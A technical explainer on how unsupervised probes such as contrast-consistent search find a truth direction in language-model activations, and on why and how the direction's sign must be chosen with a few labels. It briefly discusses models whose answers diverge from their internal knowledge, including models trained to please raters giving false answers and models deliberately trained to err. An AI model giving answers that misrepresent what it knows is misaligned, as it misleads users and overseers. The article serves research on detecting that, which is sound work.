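# The sign ambiguity of unsupervised truth directions, and ways to resolve it

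## How a truth direction is found without labels

A truth direction is a direction in a language model's internal activations along which true statements lie towards one end and false statements towards the other. Since 2022, researchers have had methods for finding such a direction without first labelling statements as true or false. However, these methods don't determine which end means "true". This sign ambiguity results from how the search works.

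A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes an activation for each token, which is a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of the text from an activation. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results, so its weights define a direction in the space of activations. Researchers usually find the weights by supervised learning. They label a set of statements as true or false, then fit the weights that best reproduce the labels.

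### Why look inside the model

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) gives reasons not to rely on a model's answer to learn what it has worked out about a question. Training a model to imitate human writing can teach it common misconceptions, and training it to please human raters can teach it false answers that the raters fail to catch. Burns, Ye and colleagues blamed the training objective rather than a lack of ability, so they did not expect larger models alone to fix this. Supervised probes are of limited help because someone has to know the right answers to write the labels, and the worry is greatest for questions on which human judgement is unreliable.

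There is evidence that a model's activations contain information missing from its answers. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman et al., 2025) compared ways of ranking candidate answers in three models and found that scores computed from internal activations measured more factual knowledge than any score computed from the output, with an average relative gap of 40%. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (Park, Pyun and Jo, 2025) trained one probe to predict the correct option and another to predict the option the model would choose. Both probes worked, but their predictions differed.

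How much of such a gap requires a probe is a separate question. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave a small model 1,200 candidate conclusions to check, half of them valid. The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy, the share of answers that match the correct label, was exactly 50%. A supervised linear probe on its activations reached an AUROC of 0.96. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen true item scores above a randomly chosen false one. A value of 0.5 is chance, 1 is a perfect ranking, and anything below 0.5 means that the ranking is reversed. Unlike accuracy, AUROC does not depend on the threshold between "yes" and "no".

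But the model's preference for YES over NO, measured by the difference between its output scores for the two words, already ranked the conclusions with an AUROC of 0.89. The preference was so strong that the model never chose NO. Moving the threshold raised accuracy from 50% to 81% without access to the activations, and in an 8-billion-parameter model the probe's advantage in AUROC shrank to 0.008. A fair test of any probe should therefore compare it with the model's output after a similar correction. The 2022 paper included such a baseline.

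### One contrast pair, step by step

In place of labels, Burns and colleagues used a fact of logic: a clear-cut question cannot have both "Yes" and "No" as its correct answer. Take the question "Are cats mammals?" and write it out with each answer attached:

- x⁺: "Are cats mammals? Yes"
- x⁻: "Are cats mammals? No"

A contrast pair consists of two texts, one true and one false, and the method can use that fact without a label for either text. The model processes both texts, and the researcher records the activation at the last token of each, φ(x⁺) and φ(x⁻).

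These activations differ for two reasons. One text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and one is true and the other false. Only the difference in truth is of interest, and the difference in wording will usually be much larger. Mean normalisation is meant to remove the wording. Over a whole set of questions, one computes the average activation μ⁺ of all the "Yes" texts and the average μ⁻ of all the "No" texts, and subtracts each average from its own group:

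z⁺ = φ(x⁺) − μ⁺ and z⁻ = φ(x⁻) − μ⁻

Burns and colleagues also rescaled the activations, but reported that this matters less, whereas CCS does not work at all without subtracting the means.

Suppose, for illustration, that an activation had only two numbers, one recording the final word and the other recording truth. A second question, about spiders, gives the set some balance:

| Text | Activation | After mean normalisation |
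|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? Yes | (5, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Are cats mammals? No | (−5, −1) | (0, −1) |
| Are spiders mammals? Yes | (5, −1) | (0, −1) |
| Are spiders mammals? No | (−5, 1) | (0, 1) |

The averages are (5, 0) and (−5, 0), so the subtraction removes the final word and keeps truth. Had the second question been about dogs, every "Yes" text would have been true, the averages would have been (5, 1) and (−5, −1), and the subtraction would have removed truth as well. Burns and colleagues balanced their datasets between the two answers. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests unbalanced sets of solutions to school mathematics problems. The unsupervised probes did much worse when trained only on correct solutions, as the arithmetic predicts. When trained only on incorrect solutions, they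 did as well as on balanced data or better. This surprised the researchers, and the arithmetic does not predict it, so real activations are evidently more complicated than the table.

The probe then turns each normalised activation into a probability that the text is true:

p(x) = σ(θ·z + b)

Here θ is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. With θ = (0, 3) and b = 0, the "Yes" text about cats gets σ(3), or about 0.95, and the "No" text gets σ(−3), or about 0.05. That gives two estimates of the probability that the answer is "Yes", namely p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻). In practice they rarely agree exactly, so the method averages them:

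p(answer is "Yes") = ½ (p(x⁺) + 1 − p(x⁻))

For the cats the average is 0.95. It lies above 0.5, so the prediction is "Yes".

### The two terms of the CCS loss

The weights (0, 3) were chosen by hand for the example. Contrast-consistent search, or CCS, finds weights by minimising a loss, a number that measures how badly a probe violates what one expects of truth. The loss has two terms, which CCS adds together and averages over all the contrast pairs. One is the consistency loss:

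(p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻)))²

It is zero when the probabilities of the two texts sum to one, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The pair about cats satisfies this. So does a useless probe that assigns 0.5 to every text, which is why CCS needs the confidence loss as well:

min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The confidence term is small when at least one of the two probabilities is close to zero. The useless probe has a loss of 0.25 on every pair, and the probe in the example has a loss of about 0.002. Burns and colleagues interpret the term as the law of excluded middle, the principle that every statement is either true or false. Confidence alone would not be enough either, because a probe could then assign a probability of zero to both texts. In their experiments, they ran the minimisation ten times from random starting weights and kept the run with the lowest loss, which also requires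 no labels.

The method can find a truth direction only if the model represents truth. It assumes that a supervised probe could separate true statements from false ones if labels were available, and therefore that the model can distinguish them and does so while processing them.

### The top-component method

A shorter method, which Burns and colleagues call contrastive representation clustering by the top principal component (CRC-TPC), uses the same pairs. For each question, it subtracts the normalised activation of the "No" text from that of the "Yes" text. It then takes the first principal component of these differences, the direction along which they vary most, as the truth direction. Questions whose difference is positive along this direction go into one group, and the rest go into the other. In the example, the differences are (0, 2) for cats and (0, −2) for spiders, so they vary only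 along the coordinate that records truth.

It looks like a different idea from CCS, but the algebra of variance brings the two close together. Write a for the score of a "Yes" text along some direction and b for the score of its "No" partner. Then

Var(a − b) = Var(a) + Var(b) − 2 Cov(a, b)

The two variances are large when scores lie far from zero, which is roughly what the confidence loss rewards. The covariance is negative when the two halves of a pair tend to have opposite scores, which the consistency loss rewards. Picking the direction with the greatest variance therefore favours both properties.

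### The 2022 results

Burns and colleagues tested the methods on ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics, story endings and yes-no questions, with about nine prompt wordings for each. They ran six models but left T0 out of the averages because it had been trained on nine of the ten datasets. The baseline is the model's own answer without worked examples ("zero-shot"). "Calibrated" means that they shifted the threshold so that half of the answers fell on each side.

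| Method | Average accuracy, five models | Standard deviation across prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot answers | 62.8% | 6.9 |
| Calibrated zero-shot answers | 67.2% | 6.1 |
| Top-component method | 70.1% | 4.1 |
| CCS | 71.2% | 3.2 |
| Supervised probe | 83.7% | 2.4 |

The models are now old and small, and the unsupervised figures use the better of the two possible ways of labelling the groups, so the results are mainly of historical interest. They still showed that unlabelled activations can yield answers at least as good as the model's own. CCS beat the calibrated answers by almost 13 points on T5 but fell 2 points short of them on RoBERTa. In a separate test, Burns and colleagues set up a version of DeBERTa so that its output should carry little information about the sentiment of product reviews. CCS still reached 93.7%, against 71.6% for the calibrated output, which made it less likely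 that CCS was merely recovering the output.

The top-component method scored within about a point of CCS without a specially designed loss. Most of the two methods' performance must therefore come from what they share, the contrast pairs and their normalisation. When paired texts differ in little except truth, a standard statistical tool will often find the direction. CCS sometimes did well when trained on a single contrast pair, although its results then varied a good deal between datasets.

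### What the loss is doing

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, tested what each term of the CCS loss contributes, using Llama-2-7b and a symmetrical variant of the confidence loss. On statements about which country a city lies in, accuracy was 99% with the full loss, 98% with the confidence loss alone, and 70% with the consistency loss alone. If the confidence loss served only to exclude the probe that assigns 0.5 to everything, other ways of excluding that probe should have restored the accuracy. They tried forcing the weights to have a fixed length and removing directions in which the data do not vary, but neither method restored it, and nor did using both together.

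Schouten and Bloem's explanation is that the confidence loss pulls the probe towards directions in which the activations vary a lot. Where the activations vary little, all the scores are close to zero and all the probabilities are close to 0.5, so each pair sums to about one whether or not the direction represents truth. The goal is to find a direction where the scores for the two halves of a pair cancel out *relative to* how much the activations vary there, a property they call relative contrast consistency.

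Stated that way, the search no longer needs trial and error. Let X⁺ and X⁻ be the tables of normalised activations for the "Yes" and "No" texts, with one row per question. Comparing the variation of the sum X⁺ + X⁻ with that of the activations themselves leads to the equation

(X⁺ᵀX⁻ + X⁻ᵀX⁺) n = λ n

where ᵀ means that rows and columns trade places. This is an eigenproblem: its solutions are the directions n that the matrix in brackets only stretches or reverses, and the eigenvalue λ measures by how much. The direction with the most negative λ is the candidate for truth. In terms of the variance formula above, the equation keeps the covariance and drops the two separate variances. A direction in which activations vary for reasons unrelated to the contrast thus gets no credit for that variation.

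The top-component method does give such credit, which can make it fail. When Schouten and Bloem read the activations at the full stop after the answer instead of at the answer itself, the method's accuracy on the city statements was 51%, against 99% for the eigenproblem, because the truth direction was the second component instead of the first.

The eigenproblem also avoids random starting weights, which can strongly affect CCS. On one dataset of sentence pairs, CCS accuracy ranged from 49% to 90% over 30 starts. The problem persists in newer models. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that 70 of 100 CCS runs on Gemma 3 reached at least 90% accuracy on generic factual questions. Where CCS was stable, the eigenproblem matched it almost exactly, and elsewhere it fell between the best and worst CCS runs.

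A better search cannot make up for pairs that differ in more than truth. In COPA, a dataset about everyday causes and effects, the model has to choose, for instance, whether guests who were served dinner were gracious or went hungry. Schouten and Bloem found that the strongest direction separated pleasant options from unpleasant ones, while their second direction predicted the correct answer 70% of the time. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that arbitrary features, and not only knowledge, can satisfy the consistency that CCS searches for. The problem also arises in practice. When Canavan and colleagues gave each mathematics problem a character who agreed with one of the proposed solutions, the accuracy of most methods they tested dropped by more than 10 percentage points.

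Even when the pairs are good and the direction is right, its sign is undetermined. Changing the weights from (0, 3) to (0, −3) leaves the loss on the pair about cats the same but changes the prediction to "No". Burns and colleagues acknowledge this when discussing their prediction rule. They note that one still has to determine whether a value above 0.5 means "Yes" or "No", because the CCS loss does not specify it.

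## Why the method leaves the sign open

Reversing the signs of a linear probe's weights and constant produces its mirror image, which gives the opposite answer to every question. CCS and the top-component method both look for the direction that best fits the unlabelled data. Algebraically, a probe and its mirror image fit equally well, except for an asymmetry in the CCS formula that doesn't help identify the right one. Neither method can therefore determine which of the two is right.

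### Reversing a CCS probe

The mirror image of a CCS probe p(x) = σ(θ·z + b) has weights −θ and constant −b, so the number inside the sigmoid changes sign. Because σ(−u) = 1 − σ(u), the mirror image assigns the same text a probability of 1 − p(x), so a text that scores 0.95 with the original probe scores 0.05 with the mirror image.

The answer depends on whether the average ½(p⁺ + 1 − p⁻) is above or below 0.5, where p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities of the "Yes" text and the "No" text. Replacing each probability with one minus itself changes the average to ½(1 − p⁺ + p⁻). This is one minus the old value, so it lies on the other side of 0.5 and every "Yes" answer becomes "No", and vice versa.

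The consistency loss simplifies to (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)². For the mirror image it comes to

((1 − p⁺) + (1 − p⁻) − 1)² = (1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² = (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)²

The expression in the bracket has changed sign, but squaring removes the change, so both probes have the same consistency loss on every pair.

The confidence loss is min{p⁺, p⁻}². For the mirror image it is min{1 − p⁺, 1 − p⁻}², or (1 − max{p⁺, p⁻})². The original's loss is therefore the squared distance of its smaller probability from 0, and the mirror image's loss is the squared distance of the original's larger probability from 1. These distances are equal exactly when p⁺ and p⁻ sum to one, as they do in the pair about cats, so a perfectly consistent probe has the same total loss as its mirror image. Roger (2023) states in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* that the CCS loss consequently cannot distinguish a probe that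 classifies all statements correctly from one that classifies them all incorrectly.

### "Neither" costs less than "both"

When the two probabilities don't sum to one, the published loss does differ between a probe and its mirror image. Take a pair with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2:

| | p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
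| Mirror image | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |

The probe assigns both answers a low probability of being true, and its mirror image assigns both a high one. These mistakes are equally bad for a yes-no question, but the mirror image's loss is more than twice as high. In general, the mirror image's loss exceeds the original's by (1 − p⁺ − p⁻)(1 − |p⁺ − p⁻|), which is positive whenever the two probabilities sum to less than one.

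The difference comes from an arbitrary choice in the formula. The confidence term is small only when a probability is close to 0, and a term that was small only when a probability was close to 1 would serve the same purpose with the opposite bias. Roger worked out the effect on a probe that outputs the same number for every text. The published loss is lowest when that number is 0.4, rather than 0.5 as one would expect. The loss is 0.2 at 0.4 and 0.4 at 0.6, although both numbers are equally far from 0.5.

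Farquhar and colleagues, in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, call this downward bias unmotivated and remove it by changing the confidence term to

min{p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺, 1 − p⁻}²

Reversing the probe only reorders these four numbers, so the minimum stays the same and the ambiguity is exact for every pair. For example, the pair in the table has a loss of 0.50 under either sign.

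Real probes are rarely perfectly consistent, so under the published formula one sign will usually have a slightly lower loss than the other. Another way of reversing the probe suggests that this difference doesn't indicate which sign matches the truth. If the weighted sums for the two texts cancel, so that θ·z⁻ = −θ·z⁺, then reversing the weights θ but leaving the constant b alone swaps the probabilities of the "Yes" and "No" texts. Both terms of the published loss treat the two texts alike, so the loss stays exactly the same although the prediction flips. This holds even if p⁺ and p⁻ don't sum to one.

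The published loss can therefore separate the two signs only where the weighted sums don't cancel, which happens when the two activations share a component along the probe's direction. This component reflects things such as the question's topic, and there is no general reason to expect it to give the correct sign the lower loss.

Under the symmetric loss, a training run is equally likely to produce either sign. Farquhar and colleagues drew the starting weights at random from a distribution centred on zero and started b at zero, so any starting point was as likely as its reverse. Training from the reversed starting point mirrors every step and ends at the mirror-image probe.

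### The top component and the labels within a pair

The top-component method has no such quirk. Its direction v is an eigenvector of the covariance matrix C of the differences within pairs, which means that Cv = λv, where λ is the variance along v. Multiplying both sides by −1 gives

C(−v) = λ(−v)

so −v is an eigenvector too, with the same variance. The method asks for the direction of greatest variance, and v and −v tie for first place. The same two lines of algebra apply to the eigenproblem of Schouten and Bloem.

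It might seem that the sign would come for free if the researcher knew which text of each pair was true and always subtracted the false one from the true one. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, did exactly this with pairs such as "The Sun is a star." and "The Sun is a planet.", and proved that the direction ignores the information. Let hᴬ and hᴮ be the activations of the two statements in a pair, and let s be 1 if A counts as the true one and −1 if B does. The difference for that pair is

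d = s(hᴬ − hᴮ)

The axis depends on the differences only through the sum of the matrices ddᵀ over all pairs. Each of these matrices equals s²(hᴬ − hᴮ)(hᴬ − hᴮ)ᵀ, and s² is 1 whichever statement counts as true. The labels drop out. Someone could scramble them pair by pair and the procedure would return the same axis. (The result requires that one does not first subtract the average difference, because the average of "true minus false" does depend on the labels.)

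Vicidomini separates three steps that can use knowledge of the facts. Writing the pairs requires it, since the writer must know that the Sun is a star to write one true statement and one false one. Estimating the axis uses only the fact that the two statements in each pair differ in truth value. Choosing which end of the axis is "true" requires labels again, but only "one global sign bit".

One of Vicidomini's experiments illustrates the lemma. On 45 pairs of common facts, the axis in a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, ranked held-out statements with an AUROC of 0.938. Vicidomini then repeated the whole procedure 200 times with "true" and "false" swapped at random within the pairs. The average AUROC fell to 0.588, and part of the excess over 0.5 comes from picking the best layer each time. For a given set of pairs and a given layer, the swaps randomized the orientation and the labels used for scoring,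 but they could not have moved the axis.

### Four pairs under both signs

The reader can check all of this by hand with a small example. Suppose again that an activation has only two numbers after mean normalisation. The second represents truth, and the first some other property of the text.

| Question | "Yes" text | "No" text | Difference | Score along (0, 1) | Score along (0, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
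| Are cats mammals? | (1, 3) | (−1, −3) | (2, 6) | 6 | −6 |
| Are spiders mammals? | (1, −3) | (−1, 3) | (2, −6) | −6 | 6 |
| Is Paris in France? | (−1, 3) | (1, −3) | (−2, 6) | 6 | −6 |
| Is Rome in Egypt? | (−1, −3) | (1, 3) | (−2, −6) | −6 | 6 |

The differences average to zero. Their variance is 4 along the first coordinate and 36 along the second, and the two coordinates are uncorrelated, so the top component is the second coordinate. Software may return it as (0, 1) or (0, −1), because the variance is 36 along either one. If a positive score means "Yes", (0, 1) gives the answers Yes, No, Yes, No, which are all correct, while (0, −1) reverses every answer and gets them all wrong.

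CCS gives the same tie. With θ = (0, 1) and b = 0, the probe assigns a probability of about 0.95 to the true text of each pair and about 0.05 to the false text, as in the earlier example. With θ = (0, −1), the two probabilities swap and the loss is identical. A researcher who saw only the activations and the loss could not tell the perfect probe from the one that gets everything wrong.

### Why more unlabelled data does not help

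The loss is an average over pairs, so if reversing the probe leaves each pair's contribution unchanged, it also leaves the average unchanged, however many pairs there are. More pairs can make the estimate of the line more precise, but they don't help determine which end corresponds to true.

The same is true of adding other kinds of unlabelled statements. A contrast pair carries the information that exactly one of two texts is true. But that is the same as saying that exactly one of them is false, so calling every true text false and every false text true fits the information just as well. A further negation, such as "Cats are not mammals", adds another pair of statements with opposite truth values, and they are still opposite after the swap. A paraphrase adds a pair with equal truth values, and those remain equal. Any number of such links can tie thousands of statements together into two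 groups, and the links will hold under both ways of naming the groups. ("And" and "or" are different, because they do not treat true and false alike, and so they offer a possible way out.)

EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, ran into this with a method it called VINC-S, which extends the top-component method. VINC-S looks for a direction w along which scores vary a lot between questions, take opposite values for a statement and its negation, and stay nearly constant when one rewords a statement. Each of these three requirements takes the form wᵀAw, where A is a matrix of variances or covariances computed from the activations. Replacing w by −w changes the sign twice:

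(−w)ᵀA(−w) = wᵀAw

VINC-S also has an optional fourth term for cases where some labels are available. The term favours directions that separate the average activation of the labelled true statements from that of the false ones. Even this term doesn't settle the sign, because it depends on the square of the distance between the two averages along w, which is the same whether the true statements lie above the false ones or below them. EleutherAI therefore had to use labelled examples a second time, to choose the sign by AUROC. Labels can settle the sign only if they enter the procedure in a way that changes when the probe is reversed.

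### What is missing, and what is a different problem

Choosing the sign takes one bit of information, but the loss alone leaves much more than that undetermined. Farquhar and colleagues proved that one can reverse a probe's probabilities on any subset of questions, not only on all of them, without changing the symmetric loss. Four yes-or-no questions can be answered in 16 ways, and for each of these some probe has the same loss.

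Restricting the probe to a single direction reduces this freedom. A linear probe cannot reverse its answer about cats without shifting its other answers too. In the example with four pairs, linear probes can produce only four of the 16 sets of answers. Choosing a direction leaves only two sets, and one bit decides between them. Knowing for certain that cats are mammals would be enough to decide, provided that the same end of the direction means "true" for all the statements. This condition can fail when some of the statements contain negations.

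Fitting a new probe on another layer or from another random start creates a new sign ambiguity. If two directions separate the same statements, their scores on unlabelled texts will be strongly correlated, positively or negatively, so one can align their signs without labels. There may be many such directions. Roger ran CCS repeatedly, each time forcing the new direction to be at right angles to all the earlier ones, and found that accuracy decreased only slightly over 20 rounds. If all 20 directions divide the statements in the same way, a single known truth value can orient all of them, but it cannot orient a direction whose scores are unrelated to theirs.

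A direction can also fail because it is unrelated to truth, in which case reversing it doesn't help. In the example, the first coordinate is positive for the "Yes" texts about animals and negative for those about cities. A probe along (1, 0) would answer "Yes" to both questions about animals and "No" to both questions about cities. Two of the four answers are correct, and reversing the probe makes the other two correct instead. With weights of (3, 0), this probe has exactly the same CCS loss as the truth probe with weights of (0, 1). The top-component method does better here only because truth happens to have the larger variance.

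Farquhar and colleagues produced this failure in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. They took film reviews, made contrast pairs from the answers "positive" and "negative", and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of both texts in each pair. The unsupervised methods classified the reviews well without the extra words, but their accuracy fell to 50% when the words were added. The top component instead predicted which word had been added, as did many CCS runs, some with 100% accuracy.

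Without labels, a wrong sign and a direction unrelated to truth can't be detected from the loss. With labels, the two failures are easy to tell apart. A good direction with the wrong sign has an accuracy far below 50%, and reversing it gives an accuracy equally far above 50%, while a direction unrelated to truth stays close to 50% either way. Schouten and Bloem's strongest direction on COPA, which tracked how pleasant the options were, had an accuracy of 53%.

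Some probes mix the two. In another experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, the prompt described a character called Alice who names a text's topic correctly unless it is a company, in which case she always gives the wrong answer. Almost half of the CCS probes predicted Alice's answers. Such a probe is right about other topics and wrong about companies, so reversing it makes it right about companies and wrong about the rest. The researchers chose the sign using only the other topics, because the errors about companies might otherwise have flipped it.

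### The same ambiguity in statistics

Statisticians knew about arbitrary signs long before anyone probed language models. *Resolving the Sign Ambiguity in the Singular Value Decomposition* (Bro, Acar and Kolda, 2007) describes the problem in the standard calculation behind principal components. The singular value decomposition breaks a table of data into terms of the form σuvᵀ, where u and v are directions and σ is a positive number. Reversing both u and v leaves the term unchanged, and the sign a computer returns is a by-product of steps meant to keep the arithmetic stable. On one small table, two routines in the same software returned opposite signs for three of the four directions. When Bro and colleagues repeatedly computed the components of a set of face photographs, some came out as photographic negatives of those from an earlier run.

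Bro and colleagues propose a convention in which each direction points the same way as most of the data, with larger scores given more weight. This is sensible for measurements that are all positive, such as the light spectra they analyse. For contrast pairs, it would amount to assuming that most correct answers are "Yes". Mean normalisation also centres the data, and they acknowledge that centring can leave the sign close to arbitrary. In the example with four pairs, their rule gives 36 − 36 + 36 − 36 = 0.

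Mixture models have a similar problem with labels. A mixture model describes data as coming from several groups when nobody has recorded which item belongs to which group. The probability of the data is a sum over the groups, and the order of a sum doesn't matter, so exchanging the groups' labels doesn't affect the fit. With k groups there are k! equally good labellings (the number of ways to order k things), and with two groups there are two, as with true and false.

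Jasra, Holmes and Stephens (2005), in *Markov Chain Monte Carlo Methods and the Label Switching Problem*, illustrate this with measurements of 1,000 crabs that a biologist suspected belonged to two subspecies. They fitted a model with two groups and averaged over many random draws of its parameters, including draws under both labellings. The draws contained two distinct group means, but the averaged probability of belonging to "group 1" was close to ½ for every crab because the labels cancelled out. Averaging CCS probes from different random starts without first aligning their signs would have the same effect, because probabilities of p and 1 − p average to ½.

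A common remedy is to impose an order, for instance by defining group 1 as the one with the smaller mean. Stephens (2000) showed that such constraints do not solve the problem in general, and described algorithms that relabel the draws instead. For many purposes, any consistent labelling will do, because "group 1" is only a name. But "true" has a fixed meaning, so a truth probe's labels must be correct as well as consistent. A rule such as "make the largest weight positive" would give every researcher the same orientation for a given probe, but it would be no more likely than a coin toss to give the right one.

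## Orientation by a few labels or by statements known to be true

On one view, the sign ambiguity is hardly a problem, because unlabelled data are enough for the difficult part, which is to find, among thousands of dimensions, a line along which true and false statements separate. The only remaining step is to choose which end of the line corresponds to true, and a statement known to be true, such as "cats are mammals", is enough to do that.

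People want unsupervised probes because nobody can check the answers to some questions. They can still choose the sign using easy questions whose answers they know, as long as the same end of the direction means "true" for both kinds of question.

Using labels only to choose a probe's sign also limits the effect of human error, since the labels contribute just one bit. Suppose people label 100 statements and ten of their labels repeat a popular misconception. A supervised probe trained on all 100 labels may learn to reproduce the misconception. If the labels are used only to choose the sign of a probe found without them, the other 90 labels outweigh the ten mistakes, which then have no further effect on the probe.

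### The procedure and the rules in use

A researcher fits the probe without labels, then runs it on an orientation set, a group of examples with known answers. If the probe does worse than chance on this set, the researcher swaps its "true" and "false" outputs.

Researchers differ slightly in what they measure and on which examples. Burns and colleagues computed the accuracy of both signs on the test set and reported the higher one. Farquhar and colleagues used the same rule in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* and called it truth-disambiguation. EleutherAI oriented VINC-S by AUROC, but for the top-component method it describes choosing the sign with the higher accuracy on the training set. Vicidomini divided the statements into five groups without splitting any pair, and scored each group with the sign fitted on the other four, so no statement helped choose the sign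 used to score it.

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) state the rule most explicitly in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*: a probe's weights are reversed if its AUROC on a labelled validation set is below 0.5. They always took those labels from the same kind of examples they trained the probe on, even when they then tested it on models trained to err. For the two unsupervised methods, they instead used Platt scaling, which turns a probe's score s into a probability σ(a·s + c), with a and c chosen to minimise cross-entropy, a loss that penalises confident mistakes heavily. A negative a reverses the probe. In a footnote, they describe this as nearly equivalent to the AUROC rule but note that it occasionally gives a different sign.

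Platt scaling reverses the probe when the true statements have a lower average score than the false ones. At a = 0, every statement gets the same probability. Raising a slightly from there lowers the cross-entropy exactly when the true statements have the higher average score, and because the loss is convex, the best a lies on the side of zero where the loss starts to fall. AUROC depends only on how the scores rank. Suppose three true statements score 1, a fourth scores −9, and four false statements all score 0. A true statement outranks a false one in 12 of the 16 comparisons, so the AUROC is 0.75 and orienting by AUROC keeps the sign. But the single score of −9 pulls the true statements' average down to −1.5, below the false statements' average of 0, so Platt scaling reverses the probe.

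Accuracy has a different weakness. Suppose a probe gives two true statements probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 and two false ones 0.7 and 0.6. It classifies all four as true, and its mirror image classifies all four as false. Both are right about half of the statements, so accuracy can't be used to choose between them, even though the first probe has an AUROC of 1. For small orientation sets, AUROC seems the safest of the three rules, since neither a badly placed threshold nor a single outlier can decide the result. With a good probe and a few dozen labels, all three rules will nearly always agree.

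### How many labels the sign needs

The number of labels depends on how good the probe is. Suppose that a probe would be right 80% of the time with the correct sign, and that the researcher orients it by majority vote: each labelled question counts for the sign under which the probe answers it correctly. With a single label, the choice is wrong whenever the probe happens to err on that question, which is 20% of the time. With three labels, the probe has to err on at least two:

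3 × 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2³ = 0.104

For an odd number n of labels and an accuracy of p, the risk of choosing the wrong sign is the probability of fewer than n/2 correct answers:

Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from 0 to (n − 1)/2

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k items out of n.

| Accuracy with the correct sign | 1 label | 3 labels | 5 labels | 9 labels | Labels for a risk of about 5% |
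|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 26.7% | 65 |
| 70% | 30% | 21.6% | 16.3% | 9.9% | 15 |
| 80% | 20% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 2.0% | 5 to 7 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.7% | 0.1% | under 0.01% | 1 |

CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy in the 2022 experiments, close to the second row, so someone could settle the sign of a typical probe from that period in a few minutes. The number of labels needed grows quickly as a probe's accuracy p approaches one half, roughly in proportion to p(1 − p)/(p − 1/2)². A probe with 55% accuracy would need about 270 labels.

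These risks are all-or-nothing. If an 80% probe is oriented with three labels, about nine in ten users get a probe that is right 80% of the time, and the rest get one that is wrong 80% of the time. No user gets the expected accuracy of 73.8%, which is only modestly below 80%.

Labelling mistakes raise the numbers without changing the picture much. If a fraction e of the labels is wrong at random, each label votes for the correct sign with probability

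p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e

If a correctly oriented probe is 80% accurate and 10% of the labels are wrong, the probe agrees with 74% of the labels. If 30% are wrong, agreement falls to 62%, and the researcher needs about 45 labels to choose the sign, instead of the five to seven needed when all the labels are correct. Additional labels make the choice less reliable only if more than half of the labels are wrong.

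The calculation assumes that the votes are independent, which is easier to violate. Ten rewordings of one question provide little more information than one label, because a probe that gets the first wrong will probably get the other nine wrong too. Twenty questions on one topic are also not independent if the probe behaves unusually on that topic.

A majority vote also discards information, because it counts a narrow answer as much as a confident one. *Sample Complexity of Nonparametric Semi-Supervised Learning* (Dan, Leqi and colleagues, 2018) compares it with maximum likelihood, which here means picking the sign that makes the known answers most probable. If a probe assigns probabilities of 0.95, 0.45 and 0.45 to the correct answers to three labelled questions, the vote is two to one for reversing the sign. The likelihood is 0.95 × 0.45 × 0.45, or about 0.19, for the original sign and 0.05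 × 0.55 × 0.55, or about 0.015, for the reversed one, so it clearly favours the original. In the paper's experiments, maximum likelihood did much better where the groups overlapped. However, it relies on the probabilities being calibrated. A probe that is confidently wrong about one labelled example can tip the likelihood, just as the outlier above tipped Platt scaling.

### Castelli and Cover on the value of a label

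Statisticians have studied the same situation more generally as semi-supervised learning, which combines a few labelled examples with many unlabelled ones. Vittorio Castelli and Thomas Cover published the classic result in 1995, and Mey and Loog (2019) describe its assumptions in *Semi-Supervised Learning and Improved Generalization*. Each example belongs to one of two classes, the first with probability η. Examples of the first class follow a density f₁ and those of the second a density f₂, so the unlabelled data follow the mixture ηf₁ + (1 − η)f₂. Castelli and Cover assumed unlimited unlabelled data and a mixture that can be separated into components in only one way. The unlabelled data then determine both components, and labels are needed only to match each component to its class.

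With n labels, the excess error (the error above that of the best possible classifier) shrinks roughly like rⁿ, where

r = 2√(η(1 − η)) · ∫ √(f₁(x) f₂(x)) dx

When the two classes are equally common, the square root in front equals ½ and the factor reduces to the integral, which measures how much the two densities overlap. The integral is 1 if the densities are identical and 0 if they do not overlap.

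The formula reproduces the pattern in the table when applied to a truth probe. If we keep only the probe's yes-or-no answers, and both answers are equally common, then r = 2√(p(1 − p)), where p is the probe's accuracy. This makes r 0.8 for a probe with 80% accuracy and about 0.98 for one with 60%. In the long run, halving the risk of a wrong sign takes about three more labels in the first case and about 34 in the second. By comparison, the error of a classifier learned from labels alone typically falls in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many labels.

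Castelli and Cover (1996), in *The relative value of labeled and unlabeled samples in pattern recognition*, went on to consider the case where the two densities are known but the proportion η is not. Unlabelled examples help to estimate η. Labelled examples are still necessary to match densities with classes, and they are exponentially more valuable in reducing the error. They are so valuable here because the unlabelled data have already provided everything except that match.

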